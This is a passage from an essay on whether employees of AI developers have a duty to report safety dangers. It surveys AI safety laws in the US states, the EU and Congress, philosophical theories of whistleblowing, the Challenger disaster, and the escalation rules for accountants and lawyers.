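This matters less if the company has made detailed promises in its safety framework, because breaking any of them is a violation that every employee can report. But the company writes the framework, and the more vaguely it describes its testing, the fewer violations its staff can report.

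### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies less time to report. Frontier developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The RAISE Act has no equivalent of California's special protection for covered employees, but New York's general labour law is broader than California's. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it breaks a law. Before going to a public body, they normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor. If the evaluator worked in New York, she would already have met this requirement.

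Illinois legislators combined features of both states' laws in SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June. The bill would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, and hire independent auditors. An auditor who inspected the raw logs could discover the wrong settings even if the evaluator said nothing, though probably not in the nine days before the release.

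### The European rules

The EU's AI Act also places the main duties on companies. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

The code's safety chapter sets out five levels of responsibility. The supervisory board oversees how the company manages severe risks, and the executives take charge of managing them. Operational teams support and monitor that work, and internal and external reviewers check it where the company has them. Of all the AI rules covered here, this comes closest to a duty that grows with authority. But only the company makes the commitment, so if a head of testing neglects her part, the European Commission can take action against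 her employer but cannot fine her.

Providers must report a serious incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days if someone dies, and fifteen days if it causes other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure alone is about fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation.

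The code treats non-retaliation as part of a healthy risk culture. This protection covers any member of staff, not only those in safety jobs, who gives the authorities information about severe risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it. Companies should also tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive gives people firmer legal rights, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff, and they can report to a regulator without telling their employer first. They can also go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if the authorities fail to act in time. An employer that punishes someone who made a report has to prove that it acted for another reason.

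The Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law. Because the AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce severe risks, a badly run safety test could be a breach, so the Directive may not have the weakness that the Right to Warn signatories complained about. Employees can safely report more when lawmakers require more of companies, which is a good argument for starting with the company. New duties on companies wouldn't necessarily help the evaluator in California, though, because she would have to persuade a European court that the Directive covers her American job.

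### The bills in Congress

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Three proposals before Congress would protect AI workers specifically, but none had become law by the start of December 2026.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report problems to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. It would cover security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law related to AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger.

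The bill is worded more narrowly than Sayidali and colleagues suggest when they praise it for protecting people who disclose a danger. An employee might have to show both that there was a danger and that the company responded badly to it. AIWI calls this a potential double burden that gives employers a ready-made defence, and wants Congress to delete the words about failing to respond. In the faulty-test case, the company could claim it was still considering its response. AIWI also wants the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. As drafted, an employee who reported only that her company had broken SB 53 might have no federal protection.

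In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

**The defence-bill amendment** would add nearly identical protections to the annual National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed it in June. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) explains that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on the final text in late November, so it was undecided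 whether the bill would include the amendment.

The Great American AI Act began as a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents to a federal centre by the same deadlines as in California. The sponsors' definition of an incident does not require actual harm, so it could cover near misses that California's leaves out. Large developers would also have to open their unredacted records to licensed auditors every six months.

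The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act does less to protect employees than to oblige companies. It protects people who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. If the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back with double back pay. But someone who reported a danger that broke no federal law would not be protected. The draft would also suspend, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It isn't clear whether that would include SB 53's protections for employees. If it did, California's evaluators could lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

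The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they moved its safety rules for companies to the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes the act's requirements as tiered by developer size. In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and considering going ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

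The table compares the laws and proposals. None of them obliges an individual employee to report a danger.

| Law or proposal | Company's deadline for reporting an incident | Who gets protection | What they can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Covered employees; others under general labour law | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53; others, violations only |
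| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | Employees, under general labour law | Violations of law and substantial, specific dangers to public health or safety |
| EU rules | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | None | Employees, former employees and contractors | Federal violations, security lapses and failures to respond to danger |
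| Great American AI Act (June draft) | 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal AI law |

### A right that nobody has to use

The obvious objection is that employees may not use a right to report. If everyone stays silent, the company may never discover the problem it is supposed to report. Protection also mostly helps employees after their employer has retaliated, so an evaluator who expects to win a lawsuit in two years may still stay silent to avoid losing her job now.

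A duty to report could make speaking up easier in one respect, because an employee could tell her colleagues that she had no choice. When reporting is optional, colleagues can see it as disloyal, especially if it delays a release they have worked on for months.

Still, people do sometimes use a right to report. Whistleblower tips accounted for around 70 per cent of the money that the US government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion, according to Luskin. But the figure doesn't show how many other people knew about a fraud and kept quiet, and whistleblowers in those cases can receive a share of the money. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no such reward, and its supporters may need to add one if they want employees to come forward voluntarily.

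From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual, anonymised summary of covered employees' reports. A high number of reports would suggest that employees are willing to use their right to report, but a low number would be harder to interpret because it could mean that there was little to report, that companies fixed problems internally, or that employees were afraid.

The case against a personal duty is also much weaker for executives than for evaluators. A chief executive doesn't need protection from a manager who might sideline him, and he can often deal with a danger himself. The risk of punishing the weakest employees is a reason to protect them before imposing a duty on them, but it doesn't justify excusing executives.

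On this view, no one can demand more of the evaluator once she has told her manager. She may choose to go to the safety committee or the Attorney General, and the company must make it safe for her to do so. If the company releases the model anyway, the company should answer for the faulty test.

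## The case for one duty owed by everyone who knows of a serious danger

A hiker who finds a footbridge washed out owes other walkers a warning, whether he is a park ranger or a tourist. Some philosophers and several engineering societies reason the same way about employees. They hold that anyone who learns of a grave danger at work, however junior, must tell someone who can do something about it.

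People who share this view disagree about where the duty comes from, and that affects who has it. A duty based on the ability to prevent harm covers anyone who knows of the danger and can pass on a warning, while one based on taking part in wrongdoing covers only people whose work contributes to the wrong.

### The duty to rescue

In 1972, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. Similar reasoning gives employees a duty to escalate:

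1. People ought to prevent a grave harm when they can do so at little cost to themselves.
2. An employee who knows of a serious danger can help to prevent it by telling someone with the power to act.
3. Telling that person usually costs her little.
4. She therefore ought to tell, whatever her job is.

In *The Ethical Investor*, also from 1972, John Simon, Charles Powers and Jon Gunnemann worked out when a bystander has to step in. Their example was the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which 38 neighbours reportedly watched without calling the police. Later investigations found that far fewer people had understood what was happening, but the argument doesn't depend on the number. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* applies their four conditions to engineers:

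- **Need:** something fundamental, such as a life, is under threat.
- **Proximity:** the person has noticed the threat, or has a role in which others expect her to look for it.
- **Ability:** she can help without damage to herself and without neglecting important duties to other people.
- **No other help:** nobody else is available to deal with it.

In the faulty-test case, the evaluator best meets the proximity condition because she has read the logs. Whether other help is available depends on what her manager does next.

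The third step of the argument is the easiest to attack. An employee who tells her manager about wrong settings may face one awkward conversation, but going over his head could end her career. BMJ's *Rescuing the Duty to Rescue* (2014) asks whether the duty applies only to rescues that require very little sacrifice. Michael McFarland, the computer scientist who wrote the Santa Clara case study, thinks that limit is too conservative and argues that an engineer ought to risk her job for a chance of preventing a near-certain nuclear meltdown. But few employees are ever that sure of a danger, and the evaluator isn't. McFarland also concedes that it is unfair to make someone sacrifice so much to prevent a danger she did not cause, and concludes that employers have to change so that she can act safely.

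Delmas (2014), in *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption*, examines whether every citizen has a duty to report wrongdoing. The common argument for this duty is that citizens enjoy peace and security, ought to help maintain them, and can do so by reporting crimes that the police would otherwise miss. Delmas accepts a narrower duty, under which citizens must report genuine wrongdoing to the authorities only if the authorities have both the will and the power to deal with it. Officials in the segregated American South, for example, had the power to prosecute white people who attacked Black people but systematically refused to.

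Delmas writes about governments, but her test is useful inside a company too. A witness does little good by giving her statement to an officer she suspects will throw it away. If the evaluator's manager won't say whether he will pass her concern on, she has reason to doubt that he is willing to deal with it. He may also lack the power to delay a release.

Even if everyone who knows of a serious danger has a moral duty to report it, the law should not necessarily punish silence. Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010) argue in *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle* that a moral duty may be defensible but a legal one is not feasible. A legal duty would work only if lawmakers could specify who should know what, keep the risk to the whistleblower low, and deal adequately with mistaken reports. They argue that whistleblowing meets none of these conditions.

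"Not feasible" seems too strong as a general rule, since lawmakers require doctors and nurses to report gunshot wounds. But a gunshot wound is easier to recognise than a bad safety test, and a doctor who reports a wound is less likely to be accusing her own employer than an evaluator who reports a bad test.

### De George's five conditions

Richard De George, a business ethicist, developed the best-known account of when an employee should go public. He was writing about the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the account in De George's words. An employee has moral permission to go public about a product's safety if:

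1. the product will do serious and considerable harm
2. she has told her superiors of her concerns
3. her immediate superiors have not satisfied her, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

She has an obligation to go public only if two more things are true:

4. she has documented evidence that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" that she is right and the company is wrong
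5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

The Ethics Centre's fuller version of the first condition covers harm from a company's policies as well as its products, and harm to employees as well as the public.

Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power* that De George's reasoning starts from a general moral principle against harm. An employee who can prevent serious harm by disclosing it has a reason to do so. But going public can hurt the company, her colleagues and herself. She should therefore try gentler methods first, and she has to accept those harms only when she is probably right and likely to succeed.

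None of the five conditions mentions rank. De George applied them to "engineers and other workers in large corporations". *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), which revisits the dispute over his analysis, argues that engineers have the same responsibilities as any other "relevantly situated employee". A secretary with the same proof as an engineer and the same chance of preventing the harm would therefore have the same obligation.

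De George's conditions set a high standard because they concern going public. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* defines a whistleblower as someone who takes information about serious wrongdoing to a person she is "not authorized to contact". By that definition, an evaluator who tells her manager, or writes to the safety committee through an official channel, is not blowing the whistle. De George doesn't require her to have convincing documents for either kind of report. Someone who believes everyone has the same duty can therefore demand an internal report on much weaker evidence than De George requires for an external one.

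The fifth condition is very hard to meet because an employee rarely has strong evidence of how regulators, journalists and customers will react to something they haven't yet heard. Requiring that evidence would mean that almost nobody ever has an obligation. The fourth condition also makes the duty less equal than it looks, because only someone with access to the documents can satisfy it. In an AI company, the obligation would fall mainly on evaluators and the few colleagues who can read their logs.

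De George wrote when employees had fewer places to take a complaint and less protection for making one. Hoffman and Schwartz (2015), in *The Morality of Whistleblowing*, revisited his conditions after US law had strengthened protection for employees of listed companies and required the audit committees of their boards to receive complaints about accounting. A direct route to the board makes the third condition easier to satisfy, and legal protection weakens the excuse that speaking is too dangerous. SB 53 gives the evaluator some legal protection and some access to the board, though the directors may not see her report before the release.

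### What Roger Boisjoly owed

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was unusually cold, and Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints would stiffen and let hot gas escape. NASA managers on the conference call challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled the engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, and all seven people aboard died.

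The table applies De George's conditions to what Boisjoly knew and had done when the call ended.

| Condition | Did he meet it? |
|---|---|
| Serious harm | Yes. The crew's lives were at risk. |
| Told his superiors | Yes. He had warned them in a memo six months earlier that people could die, and he argued against the launch that night. |
| Exhausted internal channels | No. He did not go to Thiokol's chief executive or board, and had about twelve hours in which to do it. |
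| Convincing documents | Doubtful. Gas had leaked past the seals on the coldest earlier launch but also on a warm one, and he later testified that he could not quantify his concern. |
| Strong evidence that going public would work | No. He had little reason to think a journalist could stop the launch overnight. |

Under these conditions, Boisjoly had no obligation to go public. Read strictly, they didn't even permit him to, because he had not gone to the board. That conclusion is strange, since he was right and had twelve hours left. The third condition makes sense for a car that will be on sale for years, but an employee who knows of an imminent danger may have to skip some of the steps.

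Boisjoly could also have done something short of going public. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the NASA officials with the final say on the launch had never heard about the engineers' objections. Should he have tried to call one of them? A call would have been less risky for him than talking to a journalist, and he would have needed only a good reason for someone to look again, not proof that the seals would fail.

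Boisjoly later told investigators "I had my say", and that he never took away management's right to decide after hearing an engineer's input. He saw "no point in me doing anything any further", as quoted by Santa Clara University. He felt that going further would have been disloyal. Loyalty is a weak reason to stay quiet when seven people may die, but he also had better reasons. He had already argued his case to his own managers, and NASA managers had heard it on the call, so he could reasonably assume that their superiors would hear about it.

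If knowledge alone creates the duty, he probably owed one more attempt, though blaming him much for not making it would be harsh. The managers who knew of the objections and didn't pass them to their superiors seem more at fault, which is a problem for the view that rank makes no difference.

Despite Boisjoly's restraint, people at Thiokol treated him as a traitor after he spoke publicly about the company's part in the disaster. The company eventually put him on permanent leave.

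### Davis's alternative: complicity

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that the standard theory, the kind De George defends, doesn't fit what we know about whistleblowers. He tests his own theory on Boisjoly's testimony to the presidential commission. Davis identifies three problems with the standard theory:

- **Burden:** The theory treats whistleblowing as a rescue at reasonable cost, yet many whistleblowers pay for it with their careers.
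- **Missing harm:** Many people reveal wrongdoing that has not physically hurt anyone, or harm that has already happened. Nothing Boisjoly told the commission could save Challenger's crew.
- **Failure:** Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about, so a theory that requires strong evidence of success gives hardly any of them an obligation.

Davis replaces the duty to prevent harm with a duty not to be complicit in wrongdoing. A person must reveal what she knows when all of these are true:

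1. She learned it through her work for an organisation.
2. She belongs to that organisation voluntarily.
3. She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong.
4. She believes that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks.
5. Both beliefs are justified and true.

She doesn't have to show that speaking will work, because on this theory taking part in a serious wrong is bad in itself. The theory can also explain why Boisjoly should have testified candidly. If he had let the commission accept an incomplete account of the night before the launch, he would have helped to mislead it.

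Some AI researchers describe their own position in similar terms. William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years on how to control advanced AI. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he imagines himself as a physicist who helped build the atomic bomb and then learned of Hiroshima, "knowing that I had some small share of the responsibility". He and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should not release models above a certain level of risk unless it first reduced that risk, and OpenAI made the commitment. He was still uneasy that the chief executive could overrule the safety group. He proposed other ideas to people in power, felt they ignored him, and resigned.

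Saunders's resignation also shows a gap in Davis's theory. He had planned to leave mostly quietly, until OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements destroyed his trust in the company. A researcher who resigns in silence stops contributing to the company's later work, so she may no longer be complicit. But the people at risk are no safer, and the company has lost someone who understood the danger. If knowledge creates the duty, she still owes a warning.

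Davis's theory also has trouble with honest mistakes. The evaluator's team used the wrong settings by accident, which is hardly serious moral wrongdoing. The company starts to do wrong only when somebody who knows about the error lets others rely on the score. From then on, the evaluator has a strong reason to speak, because her own team's report is misleading the safety committee. The engineer who hears the story over lunch knows about the same danger, but under Davis's theory he may owe nothing because he has contributed nothing. Yet the hiker has to warn people about the footbridge even though he didn't damage it.

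Complicity also comes in degrees. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* argues, against a related theory of corruption in public office, that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to counteract unjust practices and so in their responsibility. On that reasoning, an executive who approves a release despite a known fault is more complicit than an evaluator who ran the test. Someone who bases one equal duty on complicity will therefore find it hard to avoid concluding that some people have a stronger duty than others.

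Finally, complicity doesn't explain very well why the public protects whistleblowers. California's legislators protected evaluators in order to learn about dangers, not to relieve them of guilt. It seems more plausible that everyone who knows of a danger has a reason to speak because they might prevent harm, and that those who helped cause the danger have an additional reason.

### A duty that comes with membership

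Ceva and Bocchiola (2018), in *Is whistleblowing a duty?*, give a split answer to their own question. If whistleblowing is an individual act of dissent, it can deserve praise but isn't a duty. If it is part of how an organisation holds its members to account, it is. Jing sets out their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An organisation is a system of connected roles, each with its own rules.
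2. It works properly only if the people in those roles do their part.
3. When one of them does wrong, the whole organisation may stop working as it should.
4. Members therefore have a duty to report wrongdoing so that the organisation can correct itself.

On this view, speaking up is an ordinary part of the job. An evaluator who reports a bad test needs no special courage and is no more disloyal than an accountant who points out an error in the books. Everyone in the organisation has this duty, from the newest researcher to the chief executive, though what each must report depends on their role.

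The argument assumes that the organisation wants to correct itself. Jing objects that this is too idealistic about secretive organisations in which wrongdoing is systematic, such as intelligence agencies. AI companies also have secrets, and strong commercial reasons to release models quickly. If managers treat every report as an obstacle, calling reporting a normal part of the job won't help the person who reports.

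In *Theories of whistleblowing*, Ceva and Bocchiola (2019) suggest combining the two approaches, treating reporting as an ordinary duty and whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience. This fits the faulty-test case well, because the evaluator should be able to correct the score as part of her job and would need to consider whistleblowing only if the company won't let her.

### The engineering and computing codes

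Engineers' professional codes include a version of the universal duty. *Engineering Ethics* explains that by the early twenty-first century, almost every engineering code put public health and safety ahead of duties to clients and employers. Three societies based in the United States have codes relevant to AI work.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a rule for the situation Boisjoly was in. If an engineer's judgement "is overruled under circumstances that endanger life or property", NSPE requires her to notify "such other authority as may be appropriate" as well as her employer or client. Under this rule, an engineer cannot drop the matter just because her manager has heard her and said no. NSPE doesn't define the appropriate authority, so she has to work out who it is.

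The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) asks its members "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". This applies even if nobody has overruled the member, and the word "might" sets a low threshold. The institute doesn't specify in that clause whom the member should tell.

The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) comes closest to the faulty-test case. Its principle 1.2 gives computing professionals an "obligation to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm". The ACM adds that blowing the whistle "may be necessary" if leaders do nothing to reduce those risks. It also warns that careless reports can themselves do harm, and tells members to assess the situation carefully first.

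An invalid biology test is arguably a sign of risk, because it means the company doesn't know what its model can do. The ACM's code would therefore require the evaluator to report the fault. But the code leaves her much freer to decide whether to report it outside the company, because its wording on that is "may be necessary" rather than "must".

Even the ACM, which gives everyone the same basic duty to report, asks more of leaders. Under a separate set of principles, leaders bear "a heightened responsibility" for upholding those principles and must support policies that put the code into practice. The ACM defines a leader broadly, as anyone in a group who has influence or has managerial or educational responsibilities. The evaluator's manager is plainly a leader in this sense, and a respected senior researcher with no staff might be one too. Accountants, lawyers and doctors also ask more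 of some people, and their rules are more explicit about it.

### Why the codes have little hold on AI staff

Most AI researchers have no professional licence to lose and can train or test a model without passing a professional exam. Many came from mathematics or physics and have never belonged to an engineering society. Many US states also exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from needing a licence.

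The national council that sets American engineering licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

The ACM writes its code of ethics for all computing professionals, including students, but it can discipline only its members, and the worst it can do is expel them. An expelled evaluator could keep working at the same AI company. The IEEE's power over its members is similarly limited.

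The codes still have some use. An evaluator can quote principle 1.2 to her manager as evidence that she is doing what her profession expects, which may be easier than telling him that he is wrong. A company could also give the principle more force by writing it into employment contracts. At OpenAI, that would turn a request to raise unresolved safety concerns into a duty, and ignoring that duty could have consequences.

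### Does an equal duty ask too much of junior staff?

Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether whistleblowing goes beyond the call of duty, given that employers demote, bully and fire people who do it. Delmas cites a survey in which more than 60 per cent of whistleblowers had lost their jobs through reprisals. That survey concentrated on people who had pursued their cases with unusual determination, so it probably overstates the danger to someone who reports a problem internally and sees it fixed.

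Whistleblowers also doubt that anyone will listen. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that fear of retaliation discouraged speaking in at least 13 of its 30 cases, and that doubt that anyone would act did so in at least 12. The true numbers could be much higher, since the evidence was unclear in many of the other cases. Everyone in the sample eventually spoke, so the study cannot show how many people stayed silent because of the same worries.

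A junior evaluator probably feels both worries more than a vice-president does. She has less money to fall back on and fewer contacts who could find her another job, and her manager writes her performance review. A duty that requires both of them to take the same risks is therefore harder on her.

Bouville (2008) argues in *Whistle-Blowing and Morality* that morality has to let people decline to blow the whistle because the retaliation can be so dreadful. He also argues that it is inconsistent to call whistleblowing mandatory while praising whistleblowers as heroes, since we don't usually call people heroes for doing what anyone must.

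The best reply is that an equal duty doesn't require equal sacrifice. If a child is drowning in deep water, a strong swimmer should go in and a person who can't swim should shout for help, because both have a duty to do what they reasonably can. Similarly, a junior evaluator has to make sure that someone with power knows about the danger, but she doesn't have to cancel the release, and she usually doesn't have to give up her career. Most of what she owes is an internal report, which doesn't require heroism, so Bouville's objection applies mainly to going public at great personal sacrifice.

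A duty that covers everyone may also prevent people from leaving it to each other to report a danger. If only senior staff must report, an evaluator may assume that her manager has done it, and the manager may assume that the safety committee already knows. The warning is less likely to get lost if each of them has to check that it has arrived. McFarland describes how responsibility in an organisation can become so diffuse that nobody feels it, even when everyone's role is clear. Giving the duty to everybody could make this worse if each person expects someone else to fulfil it. An employee's duty should therefore end only when she has good reason to believe that someone able to act has received the warning.

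But supporters of a graded duty could accept almost all of this reply. If the swimmer must do more than the person who can't swim, then a chief executive who can halt a release must do more than an evaluator who can only report a fault. Everyone has the same duty to respond to a known danger, but what it requires varies with their power to help.

They would still disagree about people who don't know. Under a duty that begins with knowledge, an executive who never hears about the faulty test has done nothing wrong, and he may even benefit from not asking. The hiker has to warn others about a broken bridge he has found, but nobody expects him to inspect bridges. A company may well expect the person it pays to run the safety programme to look for problems.

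On this view, the evaluator was right to tell her manager, but unless he confirms that the safety committee knows about the fault, she must tell the committee herself before the release. She only has to explain why the score is unreliable, not prove that the model is dangerous, and evidence this weak doesn't oblige her to go public.

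## The case for duties that rise with authority: accountants, lawyers and doctors

Even a duty that everyone shares requires more of people who can do more. Supporters of graded duties want rules that state this difference explicitly. Accountants, lawyers and doctors have such rules, though the three professions disagree about how much to require of junior people.

The moral argument for grading goes roughly like this:

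1. What someone owes when she learns of a danger depends on what she can do about it and what acting would cost her.
2. People with authority can do more. A head of research can order a new test, while an evaluator can only ask for one.
3. They usually risk less by acting, because fewer people can punish them.
4. They therefore owe more.
5. Someone who can't fix the problem does her share by telling a person who can.

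If this is right, an evaluator who reports upward has done her duty, and her manager becomes responsible for what happens next.

Authority also changes what other people expect. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning child is more at fault than a passer-by who swims equally well, because the parents watched less closely once they saw the lifeguard. Similarly, employees stop worrying about a problem once they have told the person in charge of it. That person took the job and its salary knowing that others would rely on him.

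Another, practical argument is that a junior employee often has only part of the relevant information. The evaluator in the faulty-test case doesn't know whether another team has already run the biology test correctly. If she had to judge the company's final response and go to a regulator whenever it seemed inadequate, she might report a problem that someone had already solved.

The claim that senior people risk less is the weakest part of the argument. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, or IESBA (2026), cites a 2023 survey of finance chiefs and other senior finance leaders by the accounting firm EY. Of those surveyed, 68 per cent did not feel confident in always speaking up when they disagreed with the consensus, and 70 per cent did not feel confident strongly challenging the executive team on an important issue. These figures don't show that speaking up is risky for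 senior people, and they don't include junior staff for comparison. Still, it would be unwise to assume that executives find it easy to speak up. The case for grading duties is safer if it depends mainly on executives' power to act.

### Accountants: a longer list for senior people

After the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat in the early 2000s, regulators worried that accountants' duty of confidentiality stopped them from reporting lawbreaking to the authorities, and that auditors who found lawbreaking simply resigned. IESBA's *Post-Implementation Review* (2026) gives these concerns as reasons for the rules on non-compliance that IESBA approved in 2016. The rules distinguish four groups of accountants by their "spheres of influence" and what the public expects of them. Section 260 of the international ethics code covers the two groups that work inside companies.

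*The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026) reprints IESBA's international code for members of the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA). Under section 260, an accountant must act when she learns or suspects that her employer, or someone working for it, has broken the law or might do so. The section applies only to laws that are material to the accounts or fundamental to the business. Its examples include public health and safety laws, and it covers unintentional breaches as well as deliberate ones. It excludes trivial matters and dangers that break no law.

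Senior accountants are directors, officers or senior employees with significant influence over the company's people, money, technology and other resources. The definition doesn't depend on job titles. A finance director would qualify, but a payroll accountant presumably wouldn't.

Suppose a finance director finds that her company is selling heaters that failed a legally required safety test. She has to:

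1. **Understand the problem**, including which laws apply and who could get hurt.
2. **Discuss it with her immediate superior**, or with the next person up if her superior seems to be involved.
3. **Take appropriate steps to inform the board**, repair the damage, prevent a repeat and deter any breach that hasn't happened yet. She must also obey any law that requires a report to the authorities.
4. **Decide whether the external auditor needs to know.**
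5. **Assess the response** of her superiors and the board, including whether they acted in time.
6. **Decide whether the public interest requires more**, such as informing a parent company, going to an authority or resigning.

When making the final decision, a finance director has to consider whether a reasonable and informed outsider would think she had acted appropriately. IESBA warns that resigning is no substitute for the other steps, although it may be the only option left in some countries. A finance director who resigned without taking those steps would therefore usually fail to meet her duties.

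A bookkeeper who finds the same failed safety tests has much less to do. He must try to understand what happened and tell his immediate superior, or the next person up if his superior seems to be involved. He doesn't have to inform the board or check whether anyone recalled the heaters.

Neither has a fixed deadline. IESBA requires "timely" steps and tells accountants to consider how much harm could result, so they should act faster on a dangerous heater than on a late tax form.

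Section 260 permits both of them to report to an outside authority but does not require it, though other laws may. The bookkeeper may do so only in exceptional circumstances. The finance director should consider how serious the harm is, whether any authority can act, and whether the law would protect her from retaliation. If a breach is imminent and would cause substantial harm, she may report it immediately, after considering whether to speak to management or the board first. In 2012 IESBA proposed requiring auditors to report some suspected illegal acts, but it dropped the idea before finishing the rules.

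Under a similar rule, the evaluator in the faulty-test case would count as an ordinary employee, and telling her manager would fulfill her duty. But if the manager deliberately lets the committee rely on a score he knows is unreliable, he may have become "involved in the matter", and she would then have to tell his boss. IESBA's trigger also fits AI safety poorly, because a badly run test may break no law.

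The accountants' code assumes that seniority brings access to information as well as influence. In its section on accounting firms, ACCA's edition states that more senior people have more ability and opportunity to get information. At an AI developer, however, the person with the raw logs may be one of the most junior employees.

### Lawyers: the duty passes to the supervisor

Congress was also reacting to Enron when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 307 required the SEC, the US securities regulator, to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent listed companies before it. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) explains that these had to include a duty to report evidence of a material violation. The SEC set the standards in Part 205 of its regulations, *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing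 Before the Commission* (2003), which applies to a company's own lawyers as well as to outside firms.

A lawyer must report when she becomes aware of credible evidence that would make it unreasonable for "a prudent and competent attorney" not to conclude that a material violation is reasonably likely. The test uses a double negative so that a lawyer who has seen damning evidence can't escape the duty by saying that she personally drew no conclusion from it. Material violations include breaches of securities law and of directors' duties to the company, whether past, present or about to happen.

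She then follows what lawyers call the "up-the-ladder" procedure:

1. She reports the evidence at once to the company's chief legal officer, or to both the chief legal officer and the chief executive.
2. The chief legal officer looks into it. Unless he reasonably concludes that there is no violation, he must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately. He also has to tell her the outcome.
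3. If she doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she goes to the board's audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. She can go there directly if telling the executives would be futile.
4. If the response is still inadequate, she explains why she thinks so to the executives and directors she told.

Her duty to report ends at that point. A company can also set up a special compliance committee that includes independent directors. A lawyer who reports to that committee instead does not have to do anything more, and the committee can notify the SEC if the company ignores its recommendations.

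A subordinate lawyer, meaning one who works under another lawyer's supervision, fulfils her duty by reporting the evidence to her supervisor. He must then take it to the chief legal officer and, if necessary, to the board. If she reasonably believes he has failed to do so, she may report it to them herself, but she doesn't have to. A lawyer who works directly under the chief legal officer doesn't count as a subordinate and has the full duty.

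This is the clearest handover in any of the three professions. If these rules covered the evaluator and her manager, her duty to escalate would have ended on the first day, and he would be breaking the rules if he kept the fault from the people above him.

A lawyer **may** tell the SEC about a client's confidential affairs without the client's consent, but only as far as necessary to:

- prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors
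- prevent perjury or a fraud on the SEC
- put right the consequences of a violation that caused or may cause such injury, if the company used her services to commit it.

The SEC wrote these exceptions to protect investors, and none covers physical danger to the public. But most states' professional rules allow lawyers to break a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

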